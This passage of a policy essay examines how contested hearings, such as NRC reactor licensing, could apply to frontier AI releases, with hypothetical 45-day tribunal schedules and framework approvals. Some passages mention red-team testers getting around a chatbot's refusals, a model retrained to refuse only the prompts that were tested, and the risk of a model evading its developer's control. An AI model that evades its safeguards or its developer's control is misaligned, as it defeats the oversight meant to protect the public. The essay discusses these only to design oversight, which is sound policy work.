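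The final rule still lets non-lawyers represent organisations, which one proposed change would have stopped. Under that change, a residents' group near a plant would have had to hire a lawyer or stay out, even if one of its members was a retired nuclear engineer who knew the application well. The same restriction in an AI hearing would burden academic groups and small research organisations, which may have people who can test a model but no one who can litigate.

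The other would have made the parties argue the merits of a contention before the board decided whether to admit it. The NRC hoped that fuller first filings would lead to faster decisions. But a petitioner gets disclosure only after a contention is admitted, so she would have had to make much of her case before seeing the other side's documents. This would be close to impossible if she were challenging an AI model that nobody outside the company had used. She might point to a gap in the developer's safety case, but she couldn't run experiments to show that the safeguards fail.

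These concessions may have lengthened hearings. The NRC first projected that hearings would generally take 8 to 14 months, with expedited ones taking less time. The low end of the range for the main tracks has since risen by three months. A regulator who wanted hearings to take only weeks would be tempted to revive both proposals, so an AI law that promised outsiders a real chance to object would have to rule out those proposals in advance.

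Most of the commentary found so far on the hearing rule comes from the NRC, the industry and law firms. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, said that the rule "preserves public participation". The Nuclear Innovation Alliance supported clear deadlines and wanted the public to still be able to raise concerns. It asked the Commission to tell boards to apply the standing and admissibility tests strictly to contentions filed after the cut-off, and to exclude those that wouldn't significantly improve the review. Orrick similarly complained that hearings often dwelt on matters of little safety importance. Both positions assume that a board can recognise an unimportant objection early, which is easier when the objection is about flood defences than when it is about a type of AI risk that researchers have only just described.

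Intervenors have been more critical of a separate change. In *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing*, Three Mile Island Alert, a citizens' group in Pennsylvania, attacked the NRC's decision in June to hold mandatory hearings earlier. The group objected that the hearing would now take place before the safety review existed and would produce no findings. The objection about findings doesn't apply to contested hearings, which still end in a ruling. The objection about timing applies in part, since boards may now hear evidence before the staff finishes its review.

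State agencies have also objected to the wider push for speed. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* lists the Oregon Department of Energy and a New York state energy authority among the sceptics of another 2026 rule, which lets applicants reuse test data from military and Energy Department reactors. Opponents feared the rule could bypass independent civilian oversight. Hearing deadlines raise different questions, so the agencies' scepticism about this rule is weak evidence that they oppose deadlines.

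The best argument that the new deadlines are unfair is probably that the applicant has usually spent years preparing its application and knows roughly when the hearing notice will appear, while the intervenor starts when she reads the notice. The NRC estimated that a petitioner under the older rules needed 1,950 hours, which is close to a year's work for one person. She could just about do that in 11 to 13.5 months. In six months she would need one colleague, and in seven weeks she would need about six, unless the tribunal considered much less.

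It is also uncertain whether the NRC itself can keep to the timetable. Its staff must now take part in hearings while still reviewing the application, and the agency has been losing people. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that those who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks". The White House's budget proposal for 2027 would cut nearly 200 more full-time posts.

The first proceedings under the rule should begin within months, so the first rulings on contentions under it may come in 2027. The share of hearing requests that boards grant will be as informative as how long the hearings take. If boards keep granting about 60 per cent of requests, as in the past, and hearings finish on time, there will be a strong case that the old delays were largely procedural. If the share falls sharply while petitions are about as good as before, the boards will have saved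 much of the time by denying more people hearings.

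## The case for challenges decided in weeks

Even the NRC's new expedited hearings could take longer than the roughly seven weeks between OpenAI releases. Other fields have procedures designed to be fast, and some produce decisions in weeks. They save time by leaving things out, so their value for AI depends on what they omit and on whether anyone can undo a wrong decision.

### Fast decisions in other fields

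When a builder and a client in Britain disagree about a payment or a defect, either can refer the dispute to an adjudicator, usually an engineer, a surveyor or a lawyer. The Housing Grants, Construction and Regeneration Act 1996 gives the adjudicator 28 days from the referral to decide. The referring party can allow 14 more days, and anything longer needs both sides' consent. Adjudicators often work from documents alone, without a general disclosure stage. The decision binds the parties until they settle or a court or arbitrator decides the dispute afresh. Courts usually enforce it even if the adjudicator got the facts or the law wrong. They refuse mainly when the adjudicator had no power to decide or followed a seriously unfair procedure.

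This suits construction because most of the disputes are about money, and a court can later order the winner to pay it back. For AI releases, provisional decisions are much safer when they go against the developer. A tribunal could later reverse a wrong refusal, at the price of lost sales, but a wrong approval could be permanent, particularly if the developer had released the model as files to download.

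Under the construction procedure, a claimant can prepare for months and then leave the other side a week or two to respond, a known weakness that lawyers call ambush. In an AI challenge, the developer would have the prepared file and the intervenor would have to catch up.

A preliminary injunction is a court order that stops someone from acting until the court can try the case. American federal law sets no fixed deadline for one. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side. That order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can normally extend it once for another 14. A decision on the injunction itself may take weeks or a few months. The judge relies on written statements and perhaps a short hearing, usually before either side has received much evidence from the other. The injunction lasts until final judgment unless a court changes it sooner.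 The judge's provisional findings don't bind anyone at trial.

Injunctions exist to prevent harm that a later ruling couldn't repair, which is the kind of harm an AI intervenor would fear. But she would probably fail the legal test. The Supreme Court's decision in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) would require her to show that she was likely to win, that irreparable harm was likely without the order, that the balance of hardships favoured her and that the order served the public interest. The plaintiffs in that case feared that Navy sonar would injure whales, and the court held that a possibility of irreparable harm wasn't enough. A one per cent chance that a model helps somebody start an epidemic would be a good reason to delay its release for a month, but it doesn't make the harm "likely". Federal rules also call for the party seeking an injunction to provide security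 for the other side's losses in case the injunction turns out to be wrongful, and no research group could cover a frontier developer's losses. A statute on catastrophic risk would have to change both the likelihood standard and the security requirement.

Large infrastructure projects in England go through a longer procedure with a fixed limit. Under the Planning Act 2008, one or more inspectors have six months to examine an application and three more to write a recommendation. The minister then has three months to decide, and can extend the deadlines. Most of the evidence is written. The inspectors hold hearings on particular issues but ask most of the questions themselves, and they may disregard objections to settled national policy. Once the minister grants consent, opponents have six weeks to ask a court to review whether the decision was lawful.

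Sizewell shows how much time this saved. Layfield spent 26 months taking evidence on Sizewell B, while the inspectors examined its successor, Sizewell C, in six months, from April to October 2021. But the whole process still took nearly 26 months, from the developer's application in May 2020 to the minister's approval in July 2022. The developer also changed its plans during the examination, adding a temporary desalination plant because it had no settled water supply. The long-term supply was still unresolved when the examination ended. The inspectors reported that the case for consent was not made out without a solution, but the minister approved the station anyway.

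An AI tribunal could copy the rule about settled policy. If the regulator had already decided how much risk was acceptable, the parties would only have to argue whether a particular model stayed within that limit. A fixed deadline guarantees that the examination will end, but some questions will still be open when it does, as the water supply was at Sizewell C. Someone then has to decide who bears the risk.

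### The AI Safety Board bill

In September 2026 Senate Democrats Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, as PYMNTS reported in *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. The bill would set a fixed period for examining new models, but without a hearing. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), it would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release and have safety plans in place. They would also have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

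On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected. A single objection blocks such a request, so the outcome is little evidence of how many senators would have voted for the bill.

The duties Roll Call describes are all between the developer and the government. The article mentions no right for an outsider to see the model, file an objection or get a ruling, although a news summary could easily leave out something smaller, such as a comment period. It also doesn't say whether the board could delay a release after the 45 days had passed. Warner's earlier bill, from July, gave the National Security Agency (NSA) access to models before release but, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, did not make release depend on the agency finishing its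 tests. If the September bill works the same way, the 45 days give government testers time with the model before release, but nobody has to decide anything by the end of them.

Cruz complained that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". Because he was objecting to government power, he more likely wanted judges to protect developers from officials than something like a licensing board.

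A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October gives judges that kind of role. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, relaying a report by Politico, describes a procedure much like an injunction. Only the Commerce Department could bring a case, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. The model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from cyberattacks, biological weapons or a model evading its developer's control.

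The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, leaves the first decision with officials. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

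Congress may take this up again in 2027. A rival Senate draft would have let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), but the talks behind it had stalled by the day of Cruz's objection (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Democrats then won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Their 56–44 Senate majority is four short of the 60 votes most bills need to overcome a filibuster. Cruz said he hoped for common ground on catastrophic risk (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*), but the law firm Crowell & Moring warned that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

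### A 45-day challenge, step by step

The schedule below doesn't come from any bill, but illustrates how a contested hearing could fit into the Senate bill's 45 days. Suppose a developer claims that its new chatbot gives a novice no meaningful help in making a biological weapon. On the first day, the developer files its safety case and locks a copy of the model against changes.

| Days | Step | Length |
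|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | Outsiders read the safety case and file contentions | 7 days |
| 8–10 | The developer and the regulator's staff answer | 3 days |
| 11–12 | The tribunal decides which contentions to admit | 2 days |
| 13–30 | The intervenor gets access to the locked copy and tests it | 18 days |
| 31–33 | The intervenor files written evidence | 3 days |
| 34–37 | The developer and the staff file written answers | 4 days |
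| 38–39 | The tribunal holds an oral hearing and asks the questions | 2 days |
| 40–45 | The tribunal decides and gives short reasons | 6 days |

The opening steps take 12 days here, compared with about five and a half months under the older NRC rules. That pace would be reckless unless the tribunal had done much of the work beforehand. It would need a standing list of groups it had already accepted as affected or expert, with their security checks complete. It would also have to cap contentions, perhaps at three, and postpone procedural appeals until after the ruling. A group that wasn't on the list when the notice appeared would probably miss the hearing.

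Testing is the step most short of time, even though it gets the most days. Lawyers can write faster and judges can sit at weekends, but some experiments can't be sped up. In 18 days, an intervenor who thinks the chatbot's refusals are easy to get around could try thousands of automated prompts, but she could not recruit novices, give them laboratory tasks and measure whether the chatbot helped. Such a study might be the best evidence on the question. Five people working full-time for 18 days could put in roughly 500 hours, about a quarter of the 1,950 hours that the NRC estimated for a petitioner's whole case.

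The time available for testing also depends on the developer's cooperation. If the developer takes a week to set up accounts, more than a third of the 18 days is gone. The kind of access also matters. According to King & Spalding, Warner's July bill would require developers to give the government the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), configuration files, and the software needed to run it. A developer would strongly resist giving all this to an intervenor, who would probably have to test the model on the developer's machines or at a government site.

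Disputes over confidentiality could use up the rest of the time. The FRONTIER Act requires the largest developers to hire licensed auditors and publish redacted versions of their reports (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The Frontier Act*, 2026). If an attorney general thinks a developer has redacted too much, the Commerce Department has 30 days to review the redactions. One dispute of that length would take up two-thirds of a 45-day challenge. The tribunal would need either a judge who could rule on secrecy within a day or two or a protective order that let the intervenor's experts read everything from the start.

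Some of these problems would ease if the listed groups got access on the first day. They could then test for up to 30 days and would know more when they drafted their contentions. But the developer would have to open its model to several groups, including some that might never file an objection, and each one would make a leak more likely. For a model with a new dangerous ability, the extra 12 days would probably be worth that risk if the testing took place at a secure site.

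If everything worked, a 45-day hearing would fit within OpenAI's 53-day average between releases, with eight days to spare. The developer could keep releasing models at the same pace, but each would arrive up to 45 days later. The delay would be shorter if the hearing overlapped with testing the developer already planned to do. But the intervals vary, and two models ready three weeks apart would need two panels.

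### A change on day 30

Suppose the intervenor finds a simple way around the chatbot's refusals and tells the developer on day 25. On day 30, when her testing time ends, the developer retrains the model and says it has fixed the problem.

The tribunal should not dismiss the contention as moot, as a board might in a reactor case, because the developer may have trained the model to refuse only the prompts that the intervenor used. A slightly reworded prompt might still work. The tribunal should ask for results on new prompts that the developer has never seen, and running them will take time.

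The FRONTIER Act gives a sense of how long such an exchange can take. When an auditor under the Act decides that a material change has undone its earlier findings, it has seven days to report. The developer then has seven days to respond, and the auditor has seven more to say whether the response is adequate. If the auditor made that decision on day 30, its final opinion could arrive as late as day 51, six days after the ruling was due. This exchange involves only one auditor and one developer, who already know each other and have no tribunal to satisfy.

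Restarting the 45 days after every change would protect the intervenor, but a developer that expected to lose could alter the model to get a fresh hearing. A developer that found a serious flaw on day 30 might also keep quiet until after the ruling, because repairing it would mean waiting another 45 days.

A better rule would have the tribunal finish the case on the locked copy. On day 45, it could rule that the developer may not release the original model but may release the retrained one if it passes specified tests. The intervenor would have perhaps seven days to run them, and the developer would bear that delay because it made the change. If the developer had added a new ability, such as software for planning laboratory work, the tribunal would treat the altered model as a new application. The parties would still argue over which changes add an ability. The definition of a frontier model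 in Warner's July bill, quoted by King & Spalding, might shorten those arguments. It covers a model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" dangerous performance, so an intervenor could raise foreseeable modifications at the start.

### What happens when the time runs out

A 45-day limit means little unless the law specifies what happens if the tribunal misses it. The law could treat silence as approval or as refusal, and existing law has examples of both. In the United States, a company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after it applies to the FDA, unless the agency objects. In England, if a council misses its deadline on an ordinary planning application, the applicant may appeal as though the council had refused.

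Whether an unfinished case counts as approval or refusal, one side has a reason to delay. Let *q* be the chance that the tribunal would refuse the release if it finished, and *p* the chance that it doesn't finish, and assume the two are independent. If an unfinished case counts as approval, the chance of release is 1 − *q*(1 − *p*), which rises with *p*, so delay helps those who want the release. If it counts as refusal, the chance is (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*), which falls as *p* rises, so delay helps those who oppose it.

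Suppose *q*, the chance that a completed hearing ends in refusal, is 30 per cent. If the tribunal always finishes on time, the model has a 70 per cent chance of release. If the tribunal has a 50 per cent chance of overrunning, the chance of release rises to 85 per cent where silence means approval and falls to 35 per cent where silence means refusal. In general, an overrun risk of *p* raises the chance of release by *qp* if silence means approval and lowers it by (1 − *q*)*p* if silence means refusal. The side that benefits from silence therefore gains most from delay when its own case is weak, which is when a ruling is most needed.

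Delay by the developer is harder for a tribunal to prevent than delay by an intervenor. If an intervenor files too many contentions or asks for more tests, the tribunal can refuse. But the developer controls the model, the documents and the machines. It can say that a server failed or that its engineers need three days to prepare a secure account, and a judge will struggle to tell whether that is true. Automatic approval when the deadline expires would therefore reward the developer, which controls the step with the least time to spare.

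Refusal on expiry removes that reward but creates other dangers. A government that wanted to stop a company's model could appoint too few judges and let the deadline pass, without having to give reasons. A budget cut made without that aim could also create a backlog that kept every new model off the market. That is a realistic worry, given how much trouble the NRC has had keeping experienced staff.

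The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers favour the developer by letting orders expire. The Office of Rep. Trahan says a provisional order against a model expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary renews it. Automatic expiry is defensible for an emergency power, because the secretary can act before anyone has tested her evidence, and a time limit stops a hasty order from becoming a permanent ban. It is a worse guide for a challenge before release, in which the developer would be asking for permission and would hold most of the evidence.

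Under British construction law, an adjudicator's late decision generally has no force, and the claimant can start again with a new adjudicator. For a frontier developer, starting again would amount to another 45-day refusal.

US merger law is a more useful precedent because withholding documents doesn't help the companies. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. If officials ask for more information, the final waiting period begins only after the companies have substantially complied. An AI law could likewise count toward the deadline only the days on which the intervenor had working access to the model. It could also let the tribunal strike out a contention if the intervenor caused the delay.

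If the tribunal itself causes an overrun, the law could allow one extension of perhaps 14 days, with published reasons, and then put the regulator's staff recommendation into effect. The developer would be no worse off than in a system without outside challenges. The intervenor would lose her ruling, but the developer would not get automatic approval. This only works if the staff review the model independently and finish on time, and it gives them a lot of power whenever the tribunal is overloaded. Still, it seems fairer than automatic approval or automatic refusal, because neither party could be sure of gaining from the tribunal's failure to rule.

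### Drugs approved just before the deadline

Deadlines might lead a tribunal to make worse decisions, even if it always meets them. The best-known evidence comes from the FDA. A 1992 law let the agency charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the FDA accepted target dates for its decisions. The original targets were 12 months for an ordinary application and six for a priority one. A drug wasn't approved automatically if the FDA missed its target. Reviewers with doubts could also meet the target without approving the drug, by sending the company a list of deficiencies.

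*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, a 2008 paper by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, found that approvals bunched in the weeks just before the deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn by the company for safety reasons. They also had 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind, and 3.3 times the odds of having at least one dosage form discontinued by the manufacturer.

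These figures were imprecise even as first published. The 95 per cent confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8, because few drugs leave the market for safety reasons. Later that year, FDA officials disputed both the data and the conclusion in the same journal. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected errors in their data and revised their estimates, but maintained that the association survived. The original ratios are therefore best read as indicating the direction of the effect but not its size.

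Difficult drugs might also explain part of the pattern, since they could both take longer to review and cause more trouble afterwards. But the comparison group included drugs approved after their deadlines, and many of those were presumably difficult too. In 2012 *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, by Carpenter and three other colleagues, again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Its data on the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines may have cut short the discussion at the end of a review, when officials deal with the remaining doubts.

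The evidence supports some caution about a 45-day limit, though it concerns officials who decided without an opponent present. An intervenor might protect a tribunal from a rushed approval by insisting on an answer to the unresolved point, but she might also add to the rush by filing her test results on day 33, leaving the judges 12 days to hear and decide the case. The FDA had months for its reviews and still seems to have made some of its worst approvals at the end of them. A tribunal with 45 days would have less time to notice that it was hurrying, so a short extension for hard cases is probably worth the risk that a few hearings run past the next release.

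## The case for hearings on model families or safety frameworks

A 45-day hearing leaves an intervenor 18 days to test a model, and the developer's next release could arrive about a week after the ruling. A legislature could instead provide for long, infrequent hearings on what many releases have in common, such as the developer's capability thresholds, tests and safeguards. Each release would then need only a short check that it stayed within what the tribunal had approved.

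At OpenAI's recent pace, one hearing on a year of releases would cover about seven models. The NRC's estimate of 1,950 hours for a petitioner's case would then come to about 280 hours per model, and a six-month hearing might be feasible. No AI bill identified so far sets up such a hearing, but regulators of reactors and medical devices already approve some things once and check later products or changes against that approval.

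### How the NRC approves a reactor design once

Design certification is the NRC's approval of a reactor design separately from any particular site. The federal regulations in eCFR's *Standard Design Certifications* require the application to be detailed enough for the NRC to reach "a final conclusion on all safety questions associated with the design". A company that later applies to build a plant can rely on the certified design, and the NRC must then treat the matters it settled during certification as resolved. A resident near the proposed plant can still dispute local matters such as flooding, but this issue finality ordinarily prevents her from arguing in that hearing that the certified containment building is too weak.

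The company seeking certification must also propose inspections, tests and acceptance criteria that will show whether a finished plant matches the design. According to the National Law Review, the regulations give opponents an additional, limited chance of a hearing before a plant with a combined licence starts operating. That hearing covers whether the plant meets the acceptance criteria, so it is a good model for a short hearing on whether an AI release fits an earlier approval.

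The finality of a certified design has exceptions. The NRC can change the design through a new rulemaking, on its own initiative or after a petition from anyone, if it finds one of several listed grounds, including the need to ensure adequate protection of the public, a material error in the certification, or a substantial gain in safety that justifies the cost. If a plant's owner asks for an exemption from part of the design, opponents can litigate that request in the licence hearing.

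But the NRC doesn't certify designs through contested hearings. It publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and gets a report from an expert advisory committee. It may also hold a "legislative" hearing, which gathers views without trying a dispute between parties. An opponent can therefore comment on the design, but no tribunal will rule on her objection at that stage, and by the time a licensing board sits, the NRC has already settled the matter. An AI law that copied this arrangement would prevent outsiders from contesting the most important questions. To avoid that, the tribunal would have to hear contentions on the framework itself.

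A shared approval can also delay every application that depends on it, as the AP1000 design did for Vogtle. The regulations let an applicant cite a design still under review "at its own risk", so the two reviews can overlap, but the applicant must still wait for the design to be approved. If an AI developer's framework were delayed in a hearing, all the developer's releases would be delayed too, unless the law provided a way to release models in the meantime.

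### Changes an operator may make alone

Reactor operators replace parts and revise procedures all the time. A rule known as 50.59, after its number in the regulations, determines which of these changes need a licence amendment. Under eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, an operator may go ahead alone unless the change would alter the technical specifications in its licence or meet any of eight criteria:

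- Four criteria concern more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or consequences of an accident or malfunction that the plant's safety analysis already covers.
- Two concern the possibility of a new type of accident, or of a malfunction with a new result.
- One concerns design limits for the barriers that hold in radioactive material.
- One concerns a departure from the evaluation methods behind the safety analysis.

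An AI regulator should copy the criterion about evaluation methods. Without it, a developer could keep a model's scores within the approved limits by switching to an easier test.

The operator applies the criteria itself. It must keep a written evaluation explaining why it needed no amendment, and it must send the NRC a summary of its changes at least every 24 months. OpenAI would release about 14 models in that time at its recent pace, so an AI developer would have to report before each release. An application for an amendment can also lead to a contested hearing, but if the operator decides it doesn't need an amendment, outsiders have no application to contest.

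### Planned updates to medical devices

The FDA lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices get updates approved in advance. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued in 2025), a plan should generally describe the modifications the manufacturer intends to make, explain how it will develop and validate them, and assess their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each.

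The permission is narrow. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) describes the modifications as "specific, limited, verifiable". A change needs a new submission if the plan doesn't cover it or if it can't meet the acceptance criteria. According to Healthcare Dive, changes must also stay within the device's intended use.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update of this kind to Fibresolve, software for diagnosing a scarring disease of the lungs. The new version had to meet the targets the developer had set for the original, for detecting the disease and for correctly ruling it out in people without it. The developer tested the update on patients who were not in the training data, and checked that it did no worse than the old version in subgroups of patients.

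This works because Fibresolve has one job and researchers can count its mistakes. A frontier model has thousands of uses, and its developer often wants the next version to do things that the last one couldn't. A change plan would therefore suit a minor update to a chatbot much better than a new model. Even in medicine, most AI devices don't have one. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans in only 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. That is probably partly because the FDA didn't finalise its guidance until December of that year.

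### What an AI tribunal would approve

An AI law could combine finality from design certification, triggers from 50.59 and planned updates from the FDA. One possible sequence is:

1. The developer files its safety framework, together with a safety case for one existing model. The model gives intervenors something to test, since a framework on its own is only a set of promises.
2. Intervenors file contentions. One might argue that a capability threshold is too high, another that the developer's testers give up too easily.
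3. The tribunal hears evidence for up to six months and orders early access to the model.
4. Its ruling fixes the thresholds, the tests, the minimum effort that testers must put in and the safeguards required at each level. It also sets limits within which later releases need only a conformity check.
5. For each release, the developer runs the tests and files a signed evaluation. The regulator's staff repeat some of the tests. Outsiders may object that the model falls outside the limits, but they may not reargue the limits themselves.
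6. A model outside the limits goes back to the tribunal for a hearing on whatever is new about it.
7. The approval expires after 12 months unless the tribunal renews it.

In approving a safety framework, a tribunal decides how much danger is acceptable and how to measure it. It can then approve a model family if the base model, with its safeguards, stays within those limits. Approving a framework would avoid more hearings because the approval carries over from one family to the next, but it provides less assurance about any given model. A tribunal could sensibly use both, holding one long hearing on the framework and a shorter one whenever the developer starts a new family. It would need access to training records to tell when a new family begins, because two models with similar names may have been built quite differently.

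During the first hearing, the developer would have no approved framework to rely on. The law could let releases continue after closed expert review, at the developer's own risk, as with a reactor design still under review. If the tribunal rejected the framework, the developer would have to fix or withdraw the models it had released. This temporary permission should therefore cover only models that stay on the developer's servers.

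Renewal needs a similar safeguard. A reactor design certification stays in force while the NRC considers a timely application to renew it. That does little harm when the certification lasts for decades. If an AI approval lasted 12 months, a developer with a weak case for renewal would gain from every week of delay. The law could cap the extension at perhaps 60 days, not counting any delay the tribunal caused.

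### Three releases under one approval

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer wins approval for its framework in January. One threshold covers how much a model can help novices make a biological weapon, which the regulator measures with 100 unpublished problems in planning laboratory work. The base model scored 30. The tribunal sets the danger threshold at 50 correct answers but requires a hearing for any model that scores above 40, because users may get more out of a model than the testers did. It also requires a hearing for any model that is trained with more than twice the base model's computing power, given a new class of tools, or released as downloadable files.

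| Release | Score | Computing power, relative to base | Route | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March: update to tone and speed | 31 | 1.02 | Developer files its results | Up to 7 days |
| May: larger model in the same family | 38 | 1.8 | Staff repeat tests, outsiders may object | 21 days |
| August: model trained with a new method | 57 | 1.9 | New hearing | 45 days |

The three releases wait 73 days in total, compared with 135 if each had a 45-day hearing. The 73 days exclude the hearing that produced the January approval, so the saving depends on how many releases that approval covers.

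An intervenor can't argue in May that the threshold of 50 is too high if the tribunal rejected that argument in January. She can still argue that the developer's testers gave up early and that the model would score 43 with more effort. The tribunal could order another run and decide within the 21 days, because the dispute is about one number.

In August, the test catches a model that the limit on computing power would have let through. The thresholds are already settled, so the new hearing can focus on whether the stronger safeguards work. Forty-five days would be much more reasonable for that question than for an argument over the whole framework.

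A score of 45 would be harder because it would be over the limit for a quick check but below the danger threshold. The tribunal would have to decide whether the test understated the model's ability, and a run of such cases could use up most of the time the scheme was supposed to save.

### Duties that existing laws attach to frameworks

Several laws already give regulators a framework to examine. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to write a framework, give it to the European AI Office and reassess it at least once a year. The code is voluntary, but companies can follow it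 to show compliance with binding duties in the EU AI Act.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, notes that the EU code and the state laws have no common definitions, thresholds or reporting formats. A tribunal that approved a framework under one of these regimes might therefore settle nothing under the others.

The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House discussion draft from June 2026, proposed federal duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to publish a framework and, by the time they released a new model, a report on its risks. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), licensed auditors would examine the developers every six months, and breaches could cost up to $1 million a day. The audit and transparency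 duties would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them. The draft would also block state laws on AI model development for three years. According to an explanatory document quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois laws.

The audits are the closest thing in these texts to a framework hearing. An ordinary compliance audit checks whether a developer kept its own promises, so a company with weak promises can pass easily. Khan criticizes the annual audits in OpenAI's proposal for this reason. Under the House draft, auditors must also assess whether the framework achieves an acceptable level of risk mitigation, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. That is the main question a framework hearing would decide, but the draft leaves it to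 a private firm that the developer hires. The government could revoke the firm's licence for lack of independence, and the firm would be immune from claims over losses caused by a model it had audited.

None of these measures appears to let an outsider contest a framework before a tribunal. California and New York leave enforcement to state officials. According to its summary, the House draft would let federal and state attorneys general seek injunctions, but the summary mentions no challenge by anyone else. The EU goes slightly further by letting companies that build on another developer's model complain to the AI Office and letting a panel of independent scientists alert it to a serious risk. Either step might prompt an investigation, but neither makes whoever raised the concern a party to a case or entitles them to a ruling.

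The existing duties would still make framework hearings easier to introduce. Developers have to write the frameworks anyway, and some will have to open their records to auditors. A legislature could give outsiders a right to dispute an auditor's finding that a framework is adequate, which would be a smaller step than creating a licensing system.

### Whether approvals would go stale

The main objection is that a tribunal would approve a framework for one generation of models and developers would use it for the next. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve, shows how quickly that could happen. When the foundation launched it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5 per cent. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the same standard setup. If a six-month hearing had opened in March, its opening evidence would have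 described models that could barely do the puzzles, and it would have ended at about the time of GPT-6 Astra's result.

These puzzles don't measure danger, and a large gain in ability wouldn't by itself make an approval obsolete. If a model scores far above a limit in the ruling, it goes back to a hearing, as the tribunal intended. An approval is obsolete when a model becomes more dangerous in a way the approved tests don't measure, or when users find ways around safeguards that the tribunal thought were strong.

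Khan lists loss of control and AI that speeds up its own development among the risks that lack agreed methods of evaluation. A tribunal shouldn't treat a developer's plan for measuring these risks as final. It could approve the rest of the framework and let outsiders raise these risks at each release, though this would make some conformity checks longer.

Frameworks also change because companies change their minds. Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. If a tribunal had approved the old version, its ruling would have been out of date as soon as the company changed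 the policy.

But the rewrite also supports the case for framework hearings. If the approval had been binding, Anthropic would have had to explain to a tribunal why it should no longer have to pause, and an intervenor could have answered. California's law is looser, since it lets a developer change its framework and publish its reasons within 30 days. Binding approvals could lead developers to promise less, though, because a company might leave a useful safeguard out of its framework if it needed a hearing to remove it later.

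The law could reduce that danger by letting developers tighten their frameworks without permission and requiring a hearing only when they loosen them. This rule wouldn't always be simple to apply. Anthropic's rewrite, for example, removed a pledge to pause but was built around safety roadmaps and regular risk reports, so the company could have presented it as an improvement. Someone would have to decide whether such a mix of changes made the framework tighter or looser overall, or review it clause by clause.

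An expiry date limits the damage from problems that the triggers miss. The NRC's *Revising the Duration of Design Certifications* (2025) lengthened certifications from 15 years to 40 because 15 years had been too short to gather experience of running the certified designs, so renewal would have cost money without adding evidence. Millions of people use popular AI models within weeks of release, which provides that experience much sooner, so the same reasoning favours a much shorter term for AI.

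A 12-month approval is a compromise between keeping the evidence recent and limiting time in hearings. If the evidence closed two months before the ruling, the last release under the approval would rely on evidence that was 14 months old. With a six-month approval, the evidence would be at most eight months old, but a developer whose hearings took six months would always be in hearings. A renewal hearing should be shorter than the original because much of the framework would be unchanged, although an intervenor would be right to ask for new evidence on anything that newer models had made outdated.

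Tests may also stop being useful before the approval expires. Khan points out that US administrative law generally requires public notice, comments and a reasoned explanation when an agency rewrites binding requirements. The tribunal could avoid some of the resulting delay by approving a procedure for replacing test problems in advance, much as the FDA does with device updates. Staff could then swap in new problems of similar difficulty but couldn't raise the pass mark without a hearing.

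### Whether anyone would notice a dangerous change

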